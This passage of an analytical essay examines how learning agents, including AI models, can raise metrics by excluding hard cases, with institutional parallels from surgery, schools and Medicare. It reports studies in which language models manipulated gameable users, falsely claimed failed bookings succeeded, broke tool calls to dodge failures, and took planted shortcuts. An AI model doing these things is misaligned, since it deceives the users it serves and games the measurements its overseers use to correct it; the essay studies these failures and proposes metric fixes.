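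Later papers extend the result to more realistic settings. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) covers problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy. This fits a population that shrinks over several rounds better than an instant response does, and it requires a comparable penalty. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable outcome also exists when several agents learn at once in a certain class of games, if the environment isn't too sensitive to their policies.

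*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) covers environments that may respond in any way, however abruptly. If the agent can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, a simple algorithm always approaches *local stability*, meaning roughly that the agent can't gain by adjusting its choices in the states it already visits.

*Global stability* may be impossible. It requires that no other policy would earn more in the environments the mixture produces. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps, each with one safe and one risky action. The environment responds to each policy by making the action that suits that policy less well the safe one. If the chain is long enough, then for every mixture some other policy would earn more, by at least a sixteenth of the largest possible reward.

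A policy can be locally stable no matter how badly it would treat people who have left. The definition of local stability weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so once people with hard cases stop coming, the states in which the agent would serve them have no weight.

### Algorithms that use their influence

Other algorithms aim for the optimal policy, so they account for how the environment will respond. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this effect by comparing the rewards of slightly different policies. They prove that their algorithm reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly and the regularization is strong enough to outweigh the shift. The proof also assumes that, under any policy, the agent visits every state some minimum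 share of the time. That may hold if new hard cases keep arriving, but it can fail if a policy permanently removes them.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the usual update, one for the policy's effect on rewards and one for its effect on the probabilities of moving between states. The second term corresponds to the steering term in performative prediction. In simulations, the algorithm earned significantly more reward than a retraining method designed to find stable policies.

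Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests, because it allows an error on the order of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total discounted reward can't exceed 10 either, so we can learn little from the guarantee alone about how good the policy is.

"Optimal" means only that a policy maximizes its reward. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose lending changes the average credit score of later applicants. A bank that takes this into account may lend more if lending improves people's finances and they later repay more often. But if the bank's reward were the repayment rate among its current borrowers, the same algorithm could also raise its reward by driving away people who might default.

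### Longer horizons and repeated updates

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can run long enough to benefit from the departures it causes, but whether those benefits affect its behaviour depends on its discount factor. If each step is a day, a reward 30 days away counts for about 4% of its value with γ = 0.9 and 74% with γ = 0.99. A developer who wants an agent to pursue goals that take months therefore has to use a high discount factor or some equivalent, which also strengthens the agent's incentive to drive out hard cases.

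Repeated updates can have a similar effect even if each update is myopic. Suppose a company runs several versions of a program on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the best average score. If a version drives out its hard cases in the first week, its score can benefit for the remaining three. The company's choice then acts like the outer loop in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, although they studied only automatic selection.

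Some agents learn a model of the world and use it to plan. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) examines such agents when they refit their model after each deployment. Their actions influence the data they refit it to, so the process has the same structure as performative reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open whether this process converges. If hard cases have left the population, the new data contain little about them, and the agent will plan with a model that describes them poorly.

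### Losing the data about people who leave

An agent can observe a changed environment only by acting in it. When data are limited, Mandal and colleagues therefore also require the deployed policy to reach each combination of state and action at least 1/B times as often as the best policy would, for some fixed number B. The amount of data needed grows with B². No amount is enough if the agent never serves hard cases. If it serves them a tenth as often as the best policy would, B is at least 10, and it needs about 100 times as much data as it would with B = 1.

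A program that has no data on a group must extrapolate from other people, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the result may be wrong. Retraining may not help, just as it can't correct a lender's mistaken refusals. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where a program that classifies some dangerous skin lesions as harmless may never receive the data that would correct it.

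The score can improve even as it is measured on fewer cases. In an example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the loss measured only on accepted cases keeps falling as the model accepts fewer cases, so training pushes the model to the most restrictive setting available. Someone who monitors only that loss would conclude that the model was improving.

Lost data can also make the harm continue after the incentive is gone. Suppose a developer notices that weak pupils are leaving the tutoring program and changes the program's reward so that it no longer rises when they leave. The program still has little recent data on how to teach them. If it wrongly estimates that they learn nothing from easier exercises, it will keep setting hard ones, and the pupils whose results could correct the estimate will keep leaving.

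## Would AI agents rewarded on real-world metrics do the same?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose rewarding AI agents with the kinds of figures that governments use to judge schools and clinics. They argue that progress from training on human writing is slowing as the best data run out. They think agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over a stream of experience that can last for years.

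The reward would change too. At present, a language model's reward often comes from a person who judges its answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton prefer a *grounded reward*, which comes from a measurement of the world. The reward could be based on exam results for a tutoring agent, a combination of resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, and carbon dioxide levels for a scientific agent.

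Their reason is that human raters can only reward strategies whose value they recognise. An agent that learns from exam results might discover a way of teaching that no expert would have approved in advance. But advising a weak pupil to drop the course would also raise the average exam result, and a rater who saw that advice could mark it down. Replacing the rater with the exam removes this check on how the agent gets its results.

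Silver and Sutton also want agents to take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even a short-term loss, if those steps serve a distant goal. An agent that plans that far ahead has a stronger incentive to drive out hard cases.

### Correcting the reward with user feedback

Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal would not make an agent do whatever its user wants. They propose using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination.

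Silver and Sutton describe a bi-level optimisation in which the agent maximizes the current combination of signals while a second process changes that combination to raise user satisfaction. In their example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to consume the world's resources, the second process would respond to signs of human concern by changing the agent's reward before it went too far. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone games them. They add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

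Steven Byrnes (2025) objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent could game the feedback as well. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner, and one rewarded for signs of human happiness could force people to produce them. Byrnes calls the possible rewards built from 100 such signals a "100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that a better way of choosing among them doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

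Byrnes's examples involve falsified measurements or coercion, and the worst require an agent that can overpower its user. An agent needs much less power to change the measured population. A tutoring agent, for example, can steer weak pupils towards another course without deceiving or threatening anyone.

User feedback can also fail in a simpler way when one agent serves many people. Suppose 80 of a tutoring service's 100 pupils rate it 4.5 out of 5, and the 20 weakest rate it 2. If those 20 leave, the average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the average exam result rises too. Both levels of the optimisation then seem to be going well, so nothing prompts a change in the reward.

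In most of Silver and Sutton's examples, an agent has one user and would lose its whole reward if that user left. The problem arises when a company trains one agent on the results of all its customers. Even then, some combinations of signals may avoid it. If one signal is the number of pupils who stay, the second process could give it more weight, but only if the feedback somehow reflected the departures. Byrnes's claim that every option is bad seems too strong for this particular problem and for agents of modest ability.

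Byrnes accepts that developers can usually correct today's agents by watching what they do, changing the reward and retraining them. He expects this to stop working once an agent can anticipate the correction and hide its behaviour. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that these failures will return in a serious form because developers write such agents' reward functions in code rather than natural language.

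One reader replied that companies might have to solve the problem before they could build very capable agents, because a flawed reward would also limit the agents' abilities by producing papers and software that look good but don't work. Byrnes answered that a person could withhold the reward until they were sure the work was good, and that companies could make money this way until the agent could seize control of the reward. He added that a fault nobody notices does not stop a company from profiting. A company that looks only at averages might not notice that it is losing weak pupils, but one that charges each pupil a fee would notice the missing income.

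Sutton's later public comments don't settle the dispute. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he attributes public fear of AI partly to politics and favours "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose. This is a general view of the risks and doesn't explain how to write a reward that an agent can't game.

### What an agent could do with each metric

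An agent's options depend on the powers its operator gives it. The table applies the institutional cases to Silver and Sutton's three signals, assuming the reward is an average for the first two and a total for the third.

| Reward | How the agent could change what counts | Powers it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results | Turn away weak applicants, postpone weak pupils' exams, or suggest that they drop the course | Admission, scheduling, advice to leave |
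| Resting heart rate | Turn away people with heart disease, choose when users wear the tracker, or suggest that ill users stop using the service | Admission, scheduling, advice to leave |
| Carbon dioxide from one company | Move work to a site outside the boundary, buy in parts the company used to make, or recommend selling a plant | Choice of site, purchasing, advice on sales |

An agent with a single user can still change which readings its metric includes. Suppose a user's resting heart rate is 60 beats a minute on five nights of the week and 72 on the two nights after drinking. The weekly average is 63.4. If the health assistant reminds the user to wear the tracker only on the five nights without drinking, and the user skips the other two, the average falls to 60 even though every reading is accurate and the user is no healthier.

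Some of this advice would be good for the user. A pupil who isn't ready may be right to postpone an exam, and a user with chest pains should see a doctor instead of relying on an app. As with a surgeon's refusal, the average improves whether or not the advice is right.

For global warming, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward based on observed carbon dioxide levels. If this means the level in the whole atmosphere, an agent can't gain by relocating emissions, because they count wherever they occur. But one agent's effect on the atmosphere would usually be too small to measure. For example, a cement works that cut its emissions by 40,000 tonnes would not visibly change a global reading. A developer would therefore probably choose a figure that the agent can measurably affect, such as one company's emissions, and the agent could then gain by moving emissions outside that company.

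An agent with none of the powers in the table can act only through the passive route. People or activity leave because of how it does its ordinary work, as weak pupils left the tutoring program. For example, a health assistant can give advice that ill users find useless, so they stop wearing the tracker. An agent that only runs a factory's machines can slow production until customers buy from a supplier outside the boundary.

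It is usually harder for an agent to learn to raise its average by letting people leave than by refusing to admit them, because it may lose reward for weeks before anyone leaves. Refusing a weak applicant loses no reward and keeps a low mark out of the average from the start, so even an agent that optimizes only short-term reward could learn to do it. Giving an agent control over admission, scheduling or the choice of site is therefore riskier than giving it control over its ordinary work.

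### Experiments with language models

In experiments, language models have learned to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

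In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

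The ratings rose because the model exploited a flaw in how some users gave them. The measured population did not change, since every user's rating still counted and nobody left. The result is still relevant because an agent that turns away hard cases has to tell them apart from easy ones, and here a small model learned to single out one user in 50 from ratings alone.

Another setting in the same study comes closer. Users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted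 to visit New York in such weather.

A user who gives up on the trip has no failed booking to complain about. If an airline judged the model by the share of booking requests that succeeded, and excluded requests that customers withdrew, this behaviour would raise the success rate by removing failures from the count. In the experiment, the user still gave a rating, so the case still counted.

The study provides little evidence about the passive route because its conversations had at most two turns, so a model could not benefit from a user's later absence. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suggest that their method was too weak for the longer task, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

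Models can also learn to avoid the hard part of a task. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write fast programs for graphics chips. Some tasks required it to merge several operations into one. The model merged the simple operations but left out the computationally demanding one, which was the one worth improving. The researchers then gave no reward to answers that still used the standard library's version of an operation. They also note that this behaviour typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, since a trick may then be the only way to earn any reward. If so, agents are most likely to learn such tricks on hard cases.

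Recent agents often take shortcuts when they find them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicated the training data. Judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points, and one model took more shortcuts when given that prompt. Because the shortcuts were planted and didn't involve choosing cases, the result is evidence of a general tendency but doesn't show how often agents would turn hard cases away.

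### A deployed agent that learned to drop hard tasks

Few deployed language models have learned continually from their own users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that most providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and release a new model every few months. An exception is the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company retrains the model on which suggestions programmers accept. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes about two hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns in a similar way, so the method is available outside Cursor.

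Tab chooses its own cases by design. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

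Most of that improvement could have come from changing which suggestions were counted. Dropping 21% of the suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, would by itself have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. A filter is unlikely to be that accurate, so the remaining suggestions probably improved too. Based on the two published figures, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total for the same number of requests. They therefore lost little and had fewer interruptions, which was the purpose of the change.

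An acceptance rate can also reward an assistant for being selective in the wrong way. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized its Copilot assistant to maximize acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many of the suggested characters programmers keep.

Cursor's larger coding agent, Composer, learned to drop cases in a way its developers did not want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks where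 it was likely to fail.

This is exclusion in a deployed system. An example with invented figures shows how it can raise the measured success rate. Suppose an agent receives 80 easy tasks, which it completes 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it completes 20% of the time. If it tries them all, it can expect to complete 76 out of 100. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard tasks and the developer discards those examples, it can expect to complete 72 out of 80, or 90%. The success rate in the training data rises by 14 points, but users get four fewer completed tasks. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, the agent that avoids hard tasks would then score 72%, four points worse than if it had tried them.

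Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. This was harder to identify as a fault, since a question is often the right response to an unclear request. The company noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

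A broken call or a question protects the agent's reward on the same task, so neither trick requires the agent to give up reward now to gain more later. Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so its training would have given it little reason to drive users away for a benefit weeks later. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks and receive feedback less often, which could make delayed benefits matter more.

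They also argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. This is less true of tricks that remove cases from the data. A user who received a broken call may well have been annoyed, but the example was left out of training. Someone who gives up on the product sends no more feedback.

The account comes from the company itself, which does not say how often Composer broke its calls or for how long. The account also concerns tasks rather than people. Jackson and colleagues don't report that Composer learned to drive away the people who brought hard tasks, so the account is weaker evidence about an agent that deals with patients or pupils.

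### Success rates in customer service

Companies that sell customer service agents have to decide which conversations to count. The resolution rate of Intercom's agent, Fin, is the share of conversations involving Fin that it resolved. Its involvement rate is the share of all conversations that involved Fin. In 2026 Intercom stopped counting Fin as involved when it was active but never had the chance to answer, for example because an Intercom customer's own rules sent the conversation to a person.

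Suppose there are 1,000 conversations. Under the old definition Fin was involved in 800, including 100 in which it had no chance to answer, and it resolved 420.

| Definition | Involvement rate | Resolution rate | Share of all conversations resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 52.5% | 42% |
| New | 70% | 60% | 42% |

The resolution rate rises by 7.5 points although Fin has done nothing differently. Intercom has a reasonable case for the change, since a conversation that Fin could not answer reveals little about its answers. Intercom announced the change openly in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, which explains that companies can still see figures under the old definition for a time, along with the reasons Fin could not answer. Because Intercom made the change, it isn't evidence that Fin learned anything. But the new definition would reward an agent for passing on hard conversations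 before answering them, if the agent could do so and learned from its resolution rate.

The definition of a resolution allows the passive route. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its user forum, Intercom states that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. A participant in another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, explains that an assumed resolution requires 24 hours of silence, and that Intercom deducts it if the customer reopens the conversation. A customer who finds the answer useless and gives up can therefore still count as a success. This helps the score more than a dissatisfied customer dropping out of an average would, because it turns a failure into a success instead of just removing it.

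Some of these customers may try again elsewhere. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post by another forum user, points out that the correction doesn't catch someone who later calls or writes to the company's support address. The problem has moved outside the boundary, much like a factory's emissions. None of these posts measures how often this happens.

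When managers judged call centres by average call length, human staff rushed customers and disconnected complex calls, according to Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*. The article warns that containment (keeping a caller with the machine instead of passing them to a person) now has a similar effect on AI agents. Its evidence about AI is mainly the writer's experience with one bot, which could have behaved that way because of its instructions or poor design rather than anything it learned.

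### How agents differ from surgeons and schools

The institutional evidence shows that people with a metric to meet and some control over their cases often change which cases count. Any claim about whether AI agents would do so as often is an inference, since some differences between agents and people suggest they would do it more often and others suggest less.

An agent can spread a trick for raising the metric much faster than people can. Each surgeon decides how many risky patients to accept, and some will keep accepting them. Within hours of releasing a new version of Tab or Composer, Cursor can change how a very large number of requests are handled. Texas and its schools took 11 years to go through four sets of rules on special education. A company that retrains its agent several times a day could go through as many in a week, and could also correct a fault that quickly once it noticed.

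A surgeon may turn patients away for fear of losing income or reputation, but an agent has such a motive only as far as its training gives it one. A developer can change the agent's reward without overcoming anyone's fear of being fired. But professional duty and sympathy also restrain people. Tennessee's training boards, for example, accepted mothers on welfare who were hard to place, even though this somewhat worsened the boards' own results. A language model's earlier training may restrain it in a similar way, but Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on user ratings, even though their model had already had safety training.

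AI agents are easier to monitor than surgeons or transplant centres. A company can record every task its agent receives, including those the agent avoids, whereas a transplant centre can decline a kidney without telling the patient. The company can also give the same task to two versions of an agent and compare what they do, which isn't possible with surgeons. Because Cursor was tracking how often Composer made edits, it noticed that the agent was asking too many questions.

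The agent's written reasoning may be a less reliable record. Williams and colleagues had their therapy model reason before answering, and found that it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A tutoring agent that advised a weak pupil to leave might likewise write that the pupil would be happier elsewhere, as a good adviser would if that were true.

Records of an agent's work also normally end when the person leaves, and a tutoring company that advertises its average result may have little reason to trace former pupils. Although the agent has no career at stake, the company decides which cases to count and has revenue at stake.

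## Which changes to the metric or the learner remove the incentive?

A tutoring company can keep counting pupils after they leave, so that its agent doesn't gain when weak pupils quit. Medical researchers do this in *intention-to-treat analysis*, a standard method for clinical trials. They assign patients to treatments at random and then compare the original groups, including patients who stopped taking the drug or never started. If they counted only patients who finished the course, a drug with harsh side effects could look better than it is, because the frailest patients would stop taking it and be left out of the results.

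### Keeping the leavers in the score

Suppose the company enrols 100 pupils. With tutoring, the 80 strong ones would average 70 marks in the exam and the 20 weak ones 40, for an overall average of 64. If the agent drives out the weak pupils, the average of those who remain is 70. But if the company counts everyone who was enrolled on the first day, and the leavers average 35 without tutoring, the overall average is 63. Driving out the weak pupils then lowers the average by one mark instead of raising it by six.

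For this to work, the company has to get marks from nearly all the leavers, at least 17 of the 20 in this example. If it traces only ten, the result is 66, and driving pupils out still raises the average.

Counting leavers' later marks in the score doesn't require knowing why anyone left. The agent also still has a reason to make good referrals, because a student who leaves and does better with a specialist teacher raises the score. But the score depends partly on what other teachers do, and the marks may take months to arrive, so the agent has more trouble learning which of its actions helped.

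A fixed list can't cover everything. A reputation for hard exercises may discourage weak pupils from joining next year's list. For emissions, a fixed list of plants still includes a dirty plant after a firm sells it, but excludes production that a firm moves to an unlisted plant. An agent that can't get rid of a hard case may neglect it, as critics said of contractors in Britain's Work Programme.

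### A score for missing cases

If nobody can find out what happened to the missing cases, the company can give each one a default score. An agent then gains from dropping a case only if it expects it would score below the default, so a default equal to the lowest possible score removes the incentive. Cursor did much the same when it began counting Composer's broken tool calls as failures.

A very low default can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a regulator counts every patient a surgeon refuses as a death, and a patient has a 60% chance of dying with surgery and a 40% chance without it. Refusing is better for the patient, but it adds one death to the surgeon's figures, while operating adds an expected 0.6. The regulator could instead use each patient's predicted risk as the default. The surgeon could then improve his figures by refusing patients he knows are sicker than predicted.

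American school law has a participation rule. Under No Child Left Behind, a school had to test at least 95% of its pupils, and at least 95% of each group large enough to count, to meet its targets. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced that law in 2015, adds a default score. To calculate its proficiency rate, a state must divide the number of proficient pupils by at least 95% of all pupils, so pupils who miss the test count as not proficient beyond the first 5%.

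A hypothetical school has 200 pupils, of whom 140 would pass and 60 would fail. If it keeps away only pupils who would fail, its pass rate is:

| Pupils kept away | No rule | Divide by at least 95% of pupils | Count every missing pupil as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 70% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 73.7% | 70% |

The 5% allowance protects a school whose pupils are ill on the day, but the school can also use it to keep its ten weakest pupils away. Counting every missing pupil as a failure removes the incentive to do this, but also penalises the school for illness.

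Neither version covers pupils who aren't due to take the test, such as those El Paso kept out of tenth grade. When staff control the categories, as they did throughout the Texas reforms, penalizing each exclusion may work better. The risk of losing a disabled pupil's funding may have discouraged exclusions in Florida.

### Totals instead of averages

An average rises when the agent drops any case that would score below it. A total changes only by what the dropped case would have contributed. Suppose a tutoring agent has three pupils, whose chances of passing are 90%, 60% and 20%. If it drops the third, the expected pass rate rises from 57% to 75%, but the expected number of passes falls from 1.7 to 1.5. Which pupils an agent gains by dropping or adding depends on exactly what the company adds up:

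| Reward | Dropping a pupil pays if | Adding a pupil pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Their chance of passing is below the current average | Their chance is above the current average |
| Number of passes | Never | They have any chance of passing |
| Number of failures (fewer is better) | They have any chance of failing | Never |
| Number of passes, minus 0.3 per pupil | Their chance of passing is below 30% | Their chance is above 30% |

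An emissions total works like the number of failures. The last row describes a company that counts the cost of teaching each pupil.

Counting passes also rewards an agent for enrolling pupils who would have passed anyway. A pupil with a 95% chance of passing without tutoring adds an average of 0.95 passes to the total, even if the tutoring doesn't help. The company could count only the improvement over each pupil's chance without tutoring, but it would need a comparison group to estimate that chance.

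Rewarding a total instead of a rate does not discourage selection when places are limited. If an agent fills 20 places from 100 applicants, the number of passes is always 20 times the pass rate, so choosing the same 20 people maximizes both. A surgeon with a full schedule and a long waiting list is in this position. Totals mainly discourage an agent from losing people who would not be replaced.

### Widening the boundary

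The designer of a metric can also extend it to the places where unwanted cases go. The EU's border charge does this by covering imported emissions, and publishing death rates for everyone who has a heart attack, instead of only those who have surgery, has the same effect. The designer has to know where the cases are likely to go, and any boundary they choose will leave something out.

A wider metric is also less informative about any one agent. Suppose an agent prevents five of the ten deaths expected among its 100 patients. Chance typically moves the number of deaths by about three, so a fall of five is noticeable. If the metric covers 10,000 patients with the same risk, chance moves the number by about 30, and a fall of five is too small to distinguish from chance. An agent that learns from the wider metric may therefore fail to learn that its treatment worked.

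### Why risk adjustment leaves room for selection

Risk adjustment lets the agent choose its cases but is meant to keep that choice from improving its score. The adjusted score is the difference between a case's outcome and the outcome a formula predicts from the case's recorded characteristics. Refusing a patient with a 30% predicted risk of death no longer helps a surgeon whose patients die at exactly the predicted rate.

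The difficulty is that the agent usually knows things that aren't in the record. Let y be the outcome, x the recorded characteristics and u what only the agent can see. An accurate formula predicts E[y | x], the average outcome for people with the same record. The agent can expect

advantage of a case = E[y | x, u] − E[y | x].

These advantages average zero over everyone with the same record, so an agent that accepts every case gains nothing from them. If it instead uses u to pick the cases with a positive advantage, it raises its adjusted score without handling any of them better.

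Medicare Advantage is a large real-world example. Older Americans can have the government pay their medical bills through traditional Medicare, or join a private plan that receives a fixed payment for each member. The metric sets this payment, and a plan profits when a member's care costs less than the payment. Plans must accept everyone who applies in their area, but they can influence who applies through advertising and the benefits they offer.

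Until 2000, the payments depended mainly on characteristics such as age, sex and disability, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. In 2004 the government began to phase in a *risk score* that also reflects about 70 categories of disease and explains 11%. Insurers can probably predict at least 20 to 25%, according to research cited in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014). The new formula therefore narrowed the insurers' advantage, but they still knew considerably more than the government.

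Brown and colleagues show with a simple example why better adjustment can nevertheless increase overpayment. A third of people are healthy, a third have cancer in remission and a third are receiving chemotherapy. Attracting a healthy member costs the plan 1, and attracting a particular type of cancer patient costs 2. Before adjustment, the government pays the overall average cost of 8 for everyone. Afterwards it pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5, the average for cancer, for either type of patient:

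| Member | Medical cost | Plan's profit before adjustment | Plan's profit after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Receiving chemotherapy | 13 | −7 | −5.5 |

Before adjustment, the plan seeks healthy people, and the government pays 3 more than each one costs. After adjustment, it seeks cancer patients in remission, and the government pays 3.5 more than each one costs. The plan has more room to select among sick people because their costs vary more. But if the two types of cancer patient cost 7 and 12, the overpayment after adjustment is 2.5, which is less than the original 3, so only data can show whether adjustment helps.

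### What happened after Medicare adjusted its payments

Brown and colleagues used a national survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006. They compared people who moved from traditional Medicare into a private plan with people who stayed. For the years before 2004, they calculated what each person's risk score would have been under the new formula.

| People who joined a plan, compared with those who stayed | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
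|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | Rose by 0.106 |
| Medical costs in the previous year | $2,847 lower | Fell by $173 (not significant) |
| Medical costs, given the risk score | About the same | Fell by more than $1,200 |

Plans began to attract people with sicker records, as the government had intended, but these people cost no more than earlier joiners. The formula would have predicted the earlier joiners' costs well. It became inaccurate because different people joined once the government used it to pay plans, much as deploying a model changes the data in performative prediction.

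The new members tended to come from groups the formula overpaid for. For example, it put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join a plan, but men did not. Across 20 combinations of sex and disease, people were more likely to join when the formula overpaid for their group. This pattern did not exist before the formula set plans' payments.

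It is less clear how much of this the plans did deliberately. They could have aimed advertising at profitable groups, since they had detailed data on costs. But the survey also found that sicker members were less satisfied with their plans and more likely to return to traditional Medicare, which could happen even if the plans weren't trying to lose them.

Brown and colleagues estimate that the change in selection increased overpayments by $317 per member a year. They used deaths as a stand-in for members' costs, which plans did not report. In another calculation, they found that overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for new members and fell by $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier, with wide margins of error. The evidence that adjustment failed to reduce overpayments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

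Later evidence is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of all Medicare enrollees in 2007 and 2008 that found almost the same amount of selection on costs the formula missed, and another study that found less than in 2004–06. One possible reason for a decline is that the government had raised payments for everyone, which is an expensive way to reduce selection. By 2007 it was paying plans about 13% more than traditional Medicare would have spent, even before any selection, so a plan could profit by enrolling more people without choosing them carefully.

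### Inflated diagnoses

Risk adjustment also gives a plan a reason to make its members look sicker. A doctor in traditional Medicare might record "diabetes" where a private plan would record "diabetes with complications" and receive a larger payment. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Some of the difference may come from more complete records, because most doctors in traditional Medicare gain nothing by listing every diagnosis. In either case, the plan receives more money for a patient who costs no more to treat.

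The government has tried to correct this with a uniform cut in private plans' risk scores, currently 5.9%, and a new formula phased in between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that diagnosis coding raised plans' risk scores by 14% in 2024 and projects 10% for 2026, which would leave about 4% after the cut. The new formula appears to have helped, but the uniform cut does not adjust for differences in coding between plans. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the cut, while eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

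MedPAC projects that the government will spend $76 billion (14%) more on private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Selection accounts for $57 billion and coding for $22 billion, with a small saving elsewhere. The selection figure measures how much the government overpays because people who join cost less than the payment formula predicts, whether or not plans deliberately attracted them. For example, someone who dislikes going to the doctor may both cost less and prefer a private plan.

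Supporters of private plans dispute the coding estimate. Buck's memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, *MedPAC* (2026), cites an analysis by Medicare officials that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes a wider advocacy campaign to discredit the commission's findings. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference presentation that, after allowing for demographic differences, its method attributes higher risk scores to coding rather than worse health. This would overstate the effect of coding if plan members were sicker. In Brown and Duggan's data, people who joined plans had lower past costs than those who stayed in traditional Medicare, which suggests they were healthier, but those data end in 2006.

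The same presentation warns that plans may also adapt to the new formula. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* says the benefit of restricting which diagnoses count depends partly on how many of the excluded diagnoses insurers recapture. It also says the proposed correction for 2027 is too small to offset the remaining difference.

An AI agent could similarly inflate difficulty if it produced the records used to adjust its own score. For example, a tutoring agent that sets the entry test could make it confusing, so that pupils appear to start at a lower level. The company can prevent this by adjusting only for records made before the agent met the pupils, as Dranove and colleagues did with earlier hospital costs. But that doesn't stop the agent from selecting pupils based on traits the older records leave out.

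### Taking control of intake away from the agent

If a lottery assigns cases, the agent can't select them, however much it knows. Many courts already assign cases to judges at random. If there are enough cases, the designer doesn't need to know which ones are hard.

Random assignment also prevents useful matching, such as sending hard patients to a specialist unit.

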